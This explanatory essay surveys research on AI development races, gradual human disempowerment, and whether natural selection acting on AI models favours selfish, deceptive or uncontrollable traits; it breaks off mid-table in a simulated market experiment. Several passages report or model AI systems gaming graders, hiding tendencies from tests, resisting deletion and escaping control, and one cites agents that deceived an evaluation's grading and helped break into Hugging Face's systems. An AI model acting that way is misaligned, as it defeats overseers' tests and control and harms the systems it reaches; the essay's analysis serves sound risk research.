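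For short races we can ignore the small product income and work out when this dilemma arises. Two safe developers each get B/2W per round, while two unsafe ones each get (1 − p)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group if

p > 1 − 1/s

To predict which strategy wins, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers. A developer compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other if that payoff is higher. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. In such a population, safety has the advantage if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

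p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, unsafe development wins and also leaves developers better off when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, safe development usually wins. Between these two thresholds, developers would be better off if everyone developed safely, but selection favours unsafe development.

In the replicator equation, the outcome can also depend on how many developers are safe at the start. At a risk of 60%, unsafe development spreads from any starting mix of safe and unsafe developers. At 70%, safe development spreads if at least 79% of developers are already safe, and at 90% it spreads if at least 14% are. Even at 90%, a lone safe developer does worse than the unsafe ones around it because it never wins the prize.

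Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. But a developer that falls behind in the first round and then matches its rival's speed never catches up. Adding competitors worsens the problem, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

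In long races with a low risk of disaster, the model can produce the opposite dilemma, in which developers stay safe although they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. This conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. The paper also covers disasters that harm other developers in the race, but not harm to the public. Suppose each disaster does outsiders harm equal to ten times one developer's share of the prize. If we average this harm over the rounds in the same way, the risk threshold above which safety is better in a short race falls from 33% to 3%. Developers don't bear this harm, so they have no reason to behave differently, and the range in which safety is better but loses grows from 33–78% to 3–78%.

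### An experiment on falling behind

Han later helped test how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it. The leader at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

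Players often chose Unsafe even though a winner who had done so could lose everything. The chance of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and neither held up. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Nor did a separate test of their appetite for risk predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

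The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In an even race, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. Position seemed to matter too. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead imply higher odds of choosing Unsafe the further ahead they were.

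Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is that only winners and players who tied could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units at no risk. But a real developer in second place can still cause a disaster and suffer from it. The response to an opponent's Unsafe move is better supported, though Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither association shows cause and effect. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI companies, which have boards, regulators and years to think.

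### What would reverse the result?

Regulation in the race model is weak, since an unsafe developer who is found out loses only one round's product income. In the 100-step example, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 100% lowers the payoff from cutting corners against a safe rival only from 60.5 to 60.0. Reputation is nearly as weak a deterrent. Han and colleagues find that short races would turn out the same even if customers never came back, because the prize is worth so much more than the customers. Disqualification would deter more because it puts the prize itself at risk. If unsafe developers had more than about a 16% chance of being disqualified, cutting corners against a safe rival would no longer be worthwhile.

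The model also gives a safe developer nothing when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If the disaster instead happens early enough for the other developer to finish and take the prize, a safe developer's payoff against an unsafe rival rises from 1.8 to 61.8, while two unsafe developers get 48.6 each. Neither strategy can then drive out the other, and the population settles at about 58% safe. So the prediction that unsafe development takes over completely at this level of risk depends on an assumption about who gets the prize after a disaster. This reason to develop safely disappears if the disaster ruins the safe developer too.

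Developers in the basic model start at the same point and have the same abilities. If one instead starts 34 steps ahead in a 100-step race, it can take safety precautions and still beat an unsafe one, but a ten-step lead is not enough. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, extends the model to study whether it also matters who interacts with whom.

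Real developers can also make promises and choose how careful to be, rather than being simply safe or unsafe. In the model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The opposite happens to a lone safe developer in the short race. The commitment must be credible because rivals who doubt it have no reason to slow down. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, also see voluntary commitments as an alternative to blanket rules.

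*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest, and that racing isn't always the best reply to a rival's choice. Similarly, in the race model's 100-step example, a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 66%. The problem is then mainly trust, since each side still does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

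### When institutions no longer need people

In the race model, competition puts pressure on safety. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could also push people out of the economy, culture and government, even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that these systems serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. Markets, for example, also support human trafficking. People influence the systems through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper cites research that links this need to the spread of public education and political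 rights. Even harmful ideas need people to hold them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them.

The next premise is that AI weakens this dependence as it takes over more work. Deliberate control also weakens, because a strike has little force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition drives the change much as Dafoe describes. A company that requires human approval for every decision may be too slow to survive if its rivals don't.

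Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would respond more effectively to existing harmful incentives, such as the incentive to make media addictive. The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In the last step, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the milder version, they live comfortably while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the severe version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

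Technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to others, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly every kind of thinking. This argument holds only if automation is almost complete. If some essential tasks still need people and other inputs can't easily replace them, those tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and workers keep their bargaining power. But high wages would not be a reliable sign of safety. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

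People might also notice the trend and stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the companies and technologies driving the trend also put pressure on the tools for stopping it, such as laws and public opinion. That would make resistance difficult, but it could still succeed. Governments have often restricted profitable industries, and they would have a strong motive to act if most voters were losing their livelihoods.

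The claim about dependence is also hard to test, because nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone's labour is unnecessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Norway remained a democracy after oil gave its government a large income that didn't come from citizens' labour. So institutions can go on serving people whose work they don't need, but neither case is a close precedent. Pensioners can count on the support of working voters who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's oil did not put Norwegians out of work.

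*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean losing control for good. People may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why each of these might weaken, but weakened control may still be recoverable. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to strengthen their control, but if AI could already do most work by then, companies and governments would still have the same reasons to replace people with it.

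## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

Competition between companies selects among organisations and their strategies. But people also copy, alter and abandon AI models, so selection could act on the models too. Most AI models meet the standard conditions for natural selection, at least loosely. It is harder to say whether selection under human control would produce the same traits as selection in the wild. A biologist, a philosopher and their colleagues argued about this in 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS).

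### Individuals, parents and copies

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave an influential statement of the three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether AI will evolve to be selfish, that these conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. To apply them to AI, we have to decide what the individuals are:

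| Individual | Parent and copy | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy of a model | The same model on another machine | No, because the copies are identical |
| A published model | A model and a version that someone has trained further | Yes, if its traits affect how many people build on it |
| An agent (a model with instructions, memory and tools) | An agent and another that starts with its instructions or memory | Yes, if changes persist and affect which agents people reuse |
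| A company's series of models | One generation and the next | Only weakly, because each model usually has one successor |

A model trained from scratch has no parent in the ordinary sense, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection doesn't require one. Later models only need to resemble earlier ones, and they do because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training methods. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can work even in a population whose members never reproduce. But such broad definitions also cover web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, so we can't conclude much about danger from the fact that AI meets them too.

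### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best data on descent in AI come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that others can download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of these models. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, heads a family of 147 models that spans five generations. Developers made eighteen of these directly from the Granite model, five by training it further (fine-tuning) and thirteen by compressing it. Only two of the eighteen have descendants of their own.

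Models therefore differ greatly in how many descendants they have. They also resemble their relatives. Laufer and colleagues treated each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and found that models from the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random.

Surprisingly, siblings were more alike than parent and child. Suppose each child changes a trait with probability m, independently of its siblings and always to the same new value. It then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match each other with probability

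(1 − m)² + m²

If m, the chance that a child differs from its parent, is 0.2, the child matches its parent 80% of the time but its sibling only 68% of the time. Siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if m is above one half. In the Hugging Face data, the licence changed in 15% of cases and the task in 23%, so the greater resemblance between siblings must come from other labels or from families in which most children changed in the same way. Part of it may arise because Hugging Face labels a fine-tuned model with the name of its parent, so siblings can share a label that their parent lacks.

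The changes also have a clear direction. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Multilingual models have descendants that list only English, and a child model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to pressures from the market and developers' habits.

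In Price's equation, however, such changes belong to the transmission term because they happen between parent and child. They are evidence of what developers like to change. To find selection, we would need to know whether models with permissive licences have more descendants than those with restrictive ones, and we can't infer that from the direction of change. Licences also don't affect how models behave, so these data are a poor guide to the traits that matter for safety.

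### Evolution by chance

Models can also inherit from one another by training on one another's output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, analyses this with population genetics. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge consists of items with different frequencies, and its child learns from n samples of its output. Rare items drop out when they happen not to appear in the sample. The expected diversity after t generations is

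Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

where H is the chance that two random samples differ. With 200 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 138 generations.

Biologists call this genetic drift. It is evolution without selection, so a lineage can lose a rare skill even if nobody selected against it. Fresh data from the real world counteract the loss. If developers add m real examples to a much larger sample in each generation, diversity settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves 67% of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the sample is. Preserving rare items takes far more real examples, because an item that occurs once in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

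Selection also depends on how a child model combines several parents. If it trains on the average of two parents' outputs, it gets only half of an ability that one of them has, and its own child may get only a quarter. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory on the grounds that this kind of blending would dilute a useful novelty before selection could spread it. Developers can avoid the problem by merging models in a way that keeps each parent's strongest contribution. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language models outperformed all their parents. But Laufer and colleagues found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of descent.

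### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, uses Lewontin's conditions as the start of an argument that AI could escape human control. It has six premises:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because users want different things from them.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. (With the first two premises, this means natural selection applies.)
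4. Competition will make selection a dominant force, because firms and armies that insist on close human control will lose to rivals that delegate more.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and kinship and reciprocity, which limit selfishness among animals, won't protect people from AI.
6. Selfish agents that are more intelligent than people could take control from them.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building safe ones.

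"Selfish" here means behaving in ways that spread an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to. For example, a company might have two AI agents, one easy to switch off and the other built into its daily operations. Managers will tend to replace the easy one first. After many such decisions, most of the remaining agents will be hard to remove, although no manager wanted that. This is Hendrycks's best example, because people make every decision and still select for a trait that weakens their control.

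Elsewhere the definition of selfishness is too broad to support the conclusion. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and in that sense selfish AI is already common. The danger to human control comes from much narrower behavior, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and a tendency to spread at someone's expense doesn't imply either.

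The historical evidence that selection is already beyond engineers' control is also weak. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, whereas later systems such as AlphaZero learned on their own and were much harder to understand. Hendrycks takes this shift as a sign that competition erodes safety. It does show that developers will give up transparency for performance, but engineers chose the new method deliberately.

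### Is AI more like a dog or a wolf?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have often killed, or refused to breed, dogs that attacked people. This selection made many breeds obedient and gentle, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable for deciding whether selection is happening, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

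To make the difference more precise, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, which here are features of the evolutionary process itself. The main ones for AI are roughly these:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | Current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Usually exact, with changes made on purpose |
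| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals |
| Guidance | None | Developers predict the effects of changes and choose what to keep |

Boudry and Friederich consider guidance the most important factor. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems do count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. An AI system would "go feral" if it copied itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that competition among advanced feral systems would be very dangerous.

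Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. AI systems could also become the breeders. Boudry and Friederich argue that if AI systems design their own successors, foresight will guide their evolution. That is probably right, but it isn't very reassuring, because breeders use foresight to pursue their own goals. As AI takes over more of AI research, humans could lose some control over how AI systems reproduce, even if no system escapes.

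An AI system might also realise that people are selecting against selfishness and hide its own. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have a motive for hiding it. Their reply holds for how selfishness first evolves, but training could produce an unwanted tendency for some other reason, and selection would then affect how visible it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models have such a tendency, and 10 of the 100 happen not to show it in tests. A developer who rejects every visible case keeps 910 models. The share with the tendency falls from 10% to about 1%, but tests of the same kind can't find the remaining 10.

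### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller (who studies the evolution of viruses), Luc Steels (an AI researcher) and Eörs Szathmáry (an evolutionary biologist) published a warning in PNAS about "evolvable AI". The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

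Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, is a confined example of an ecosystem scenario. It produced parasites without anyone selecting for them. A harmful lineage doesn't have to be intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

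Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to control AI systems select for those that can escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose an escaped agent has a million copies, 100 of them resistant to deletion, and each sweep by defenders deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. Three sweeps leave about a dozen copies, nearly all of them resistant. If defenders miss these, the population can grow back in a form that is much harder to remove. But so few copies remain that imperfect control can still succeed if defenders follow up quickly.

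Like other technologies, AI can inherit deliberate improvements, so it could evolve much faster than living things. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated species. A language model might similarly identify an ability it lacks, find suitable code and add it.

### Facts, timing and the burden of proof

Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and in several essays. Both sides think natural selection can work in software. Boudry complains in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that most discussions of AI risk neglect natural selection.

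One factual disagreement is whether selection for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and his co-authors point out that farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps an organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control.

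Chess is a poor test because skill at chess doesn't help a system deceive an engineer or find a security flaw. Still, Boudry is right to separate the ability to escape from a tendency to do so. More intelligent systems will probably be better at escaping if they try, but that doesn't mean they will try. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether more capable models misbehave more often or hide it better.

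Another factual question is how much developers can learn from testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes this but notes that people successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

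The comparison with dogs leaves out scale, because one dangerous dog threatens the people around it, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

The dispute about deception is partly about definitions. For Boudry, deception in the biological sense must help the deceiver survive or spread. He argues that a language model can imitate deceptive people, but its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This seems too strong, because developers are more likely to release and build on a model that appears better in tests than it is. Boudry's better argument is that companies retrain models when they discover deception, which selects against it. The result depends on the empirical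 question of how often they discover it.

Other disagreements are about timing. Müller and his co-authors think that some current research is moving gradually towards an ecosystem scenario. They mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies, correctly on the evidence he gives, that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents have offspring.

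The reply in PNAS adds that researchers have already demonstrated AI systems copying themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect their survival, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without such variation.

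Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to make the question of timing more measurable. They would check whether an AI deployment can copy itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and which outside resources it can reach. An auditor could answer these questions for a particular system without settling whether AI in general is domesticated.

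Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. But Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that destroys its host usually destroys itself too, so the comparison is reassuring only while AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI system that no longer needed people could compete with them without this limit.

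Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the burden of proof. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution has killed many people. Boudry accepts, however, that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment.

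How much it matters which side has to prove its case depends on the policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which would burden few people because few have a legitimate reason to do it. Müller and his co-authors also want all AI reproduction under centralised human control, which, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "needs to be absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would end the free copying and modification of models on Hugging Face. The burden of proof matters a great deal for a measure this restrictive, and neither side has evidence that would settle how likely an ecosystem scenario is.

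### A new major transition, or a merger?

Müller and his co-authors warn of a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995. These are rare changes in how life stores and passes on information, such as the joining of genes into chromosomes, the merger of two microbes into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend, and the evolution of many-celled organisms. Szathmáry fears that in a new transition, AI could replace people or at least dominate them.

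In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey proposes a different outcome, in which humans and AI become parts of one evolutionary individual. He concentrates on transitions in which things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as a unit. Cells in an animal's body, for example, can no longer reproduce freely, and cancer results when some of them do.

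For this to happen, selection has to act on the combination, and Rainey argues that outside rules can make it do so. An experiment with bacteria illustrates how. Researchers put mixtures of two strains, identical except for a red or green fluorescent marker, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mix of colours and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, selection had preserved mixed communities. When the researchers instead chose communities at random, the green strain took over because it grew faster. Selection on whole communities had overcome competition inside them, although the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate.

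Rainey imagines a similar rule for people. The law would require everyone to have a personal AI device, and parents would have to copy what theirs had learned onto their child's. Family and device would then pass on their traits together. If some pairings led to more surviving children, selection would favour them as pairs, and people and devices might come to depend on each other more.

The logic is sound, but the process would be slow. If a pairing between people and AI led to 10% more children per generation, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half. Children would also have to inherit the pairing mainly from their parents. Rainey makes this point about the microbes in our bodies, which would evolve with us as a unit only if babies got them exclusively from their mothers. Today companies update AI systems for millions of users at once,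 which would wipe out many of the differences between families.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes two other routes. AI systems might form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other. Or AI might never reproduce but still change the conditions under which people evolve. Rainey thinks the second route broadly fits current AI, which improves through retraining without reproducing independently. It fits a company's central service better than it fits the models on Hugging Face, which have large family trees, though people do the copying there too.

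Joining a larger individual can harm the parts. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, because starting a transition doesn't guarantee control of the result. Michael Hochberg, who has worked with Rainey on the idea, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy. But a transition that succeeds in evolutionary terms can still be bad for the people in it.

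Companies could merge with AI much faster than families could. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that if an AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and decision rules, someone could copy the system into a new business and hire new people to work with it. Market competition could then select among lineages of businesses, and as a result, businesses would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well those people followed the AI's routines.

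## Which traits does selection produce in AI systems?

People who decide which AI systems to copy can spread traits they did not intend to select. For example, if users prefer assistants that agree with them, developers who build on the most popular assistants will also pass on that tendency. The Price equation separates the effects of such choices from those of changes during copying. It doesn't predict which traits will spread, because that depends on how each trait affects fitness in a particular setting. In recent models and small experiments, the favoured traits range from deception to cooperation, depending largely on what people measure and reward.

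### The Price equation with numbers

For a trait x and fitness w, the average trait changes from one generation to the next by

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄ + E(w·Δx)/w̄

The selection term contains the covariance of fitness and the trait, so it is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between copies and their parents.

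Suppose a blunt assistant agrees with users' mistaken claims 20% of the time and an agreeable one 60% of the time, for an average of 40%. Developers make one copy of the blunt assistant and three of the agreeable one, so average fitness is 2. If w is the number of copies and x is the rate of agreement, the average of w × x is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6)/2 = 1.0, and the covariance is 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a selection term of 0.1, so average agreement rises to 50% if the copies are identical to their parents.

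Suppose developers also train each copy to agree 15 percentage points less often than its parent. The transmission term is −0.15, and the average falls to 35% instead. But the developers have to keep doing this, because if they stop after one generation and users' preferences stay the same, the average rises to 41% in the next.

Fitness itself can also be the trait. If copies are identical to their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

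Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. The result requires accurate copying. It also requires each type's fitness to stay constant while other types spread, which isn't true in a race between developers.

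*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes how inaccurate copying in biology can favor a design with lower fitness. If a design has fitness 10 but half its copies fail, it multiplies fivefold per generation. A design with fitness 6 whose copies work 90% of the time multiplies 5.4-fold and outcompetes it. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because the winner occupies a lower but broader peak on the fitness landscape, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

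### When programs design their successors

Mutations in DNA are mostly small, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one, but an AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once. Harris therefore models possible programs as an infinite tree, where each program leads to new ones and never back to an old one. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

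In each generation, the model multiplies the number of copies of a program by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to the design probabilities. A lineage (a program and all its descendants) therefore grows by a factor equal to its average fitness. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Here Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one copy.

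For example, suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's lineage is still at 3 and B's has reached 512. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's descendants take over even though A had the higher fitness at the start.

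Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, and the successor is always worse, average fitness falls in every generation because there are no alternatives to select from. It would be odd for AI systems to keep designing worse ones, though Harris points out that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a later gain. The example also assumes that each program lasts only one generation, whereas real developers could reject a bad successor and keep running the old system.

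Harris introduces a similar idea, the locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only more locked copies. If every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any descendant of the starting program can reach or approach.

To see why, suppose that this highest value is 10 and that a tenth of every program's offspring are locked copies. The unlocked population can grow at most ninefold per generation, because a tenth of its offspring are locked. Locked copies of a program with fitness 9.5 grow 9.5-fold, so they eventually outnumber all the unlocked programs. If a program with fitness 9.9 appears later, its locked copies outgrow those. Nearly the whole population ends up as locked copies, which design nothing new.

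With only an ordinary chance of self-copying, average fitness may go up and down forever. Harris guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least the chance of copying multiplied by the highest reachable fitness. For example, if a program with fitness 10 copies itself 10% of the time and otherwise designs failures, its line only replaces itself, since 10 × 10% = 1.

Average fitness can also rise without locked copies if new designs are rare. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) derives this for AI lineages that choose how many copies of themselves to run. One lineage's growth may reduce the fitness of others, but average fitness still rises as long as this harm is smaller than the gain from selection. Vallier's condition suits a market in which companies deploy many copies of a few models, whereas Harris's tree suits rapid redesign.

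### Deception and objective tests

Capability can raise a program's fitness, but so can the ability to make evaluators overestimate its capability. Harris adds the two contributions:

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from capability and f_D from deception. Suppose that capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2. Total fitness reaches 10 only if both are at their maximum. If the two traits evolve independently, and the conditions for convergence hold, selection therefore maximises deception as well as capability, even though deception is worth only a quarter as much.

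The proof is sound, but it assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability and that evaluators never get better at noticing it. Selection would eliminate deception if programs had to divide a fixed amount of effort between deception and capability, and effort put into capability was always rewarded more. It would also do so if evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power. So the result applies to deception that works and takes little away from capability.

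As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as automatically scored performance on well-defined computational tasks. If no human judgement affects which programs get more computing power, fooling people brings no advantage. Harris acknowledges that programs could still evolve reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

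Replacing a human judge with an automatic grader still leaves AI systems with an incentive to defeat the test. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI capability evaluation involving about 1,200 AI agents. The agents put much of their effort into working out how the grading system operated and how to deceive it or interfere with it. Roughly 700 of them also helped break into Hugging Face's production systems.

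The remedy is also hard to apply to traits that nobody can score automatically, such as whether an assistant gives a frightened patient honest advice. Even a very high average score wouldn't rule out a disaster, as Harris shows with a model in which a single bad program can cause unlimited harm.

### A market that charged by the token

Even a selection criterion that no agent can cheat may have unwanted effects on traits it doesn't measure. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with populations of 20 agents (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026). All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

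In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market agents also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation".

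An agent had to answer 80% of problems correctly to break even in the market with fines, and three errors in a row at the start bankrupted it. To break even in the market with token charges, it had to write no more than 100 tokens per answer. The researchers told neither the agents nor the rewriting model about the payment rules. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

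Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without money. They removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
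| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

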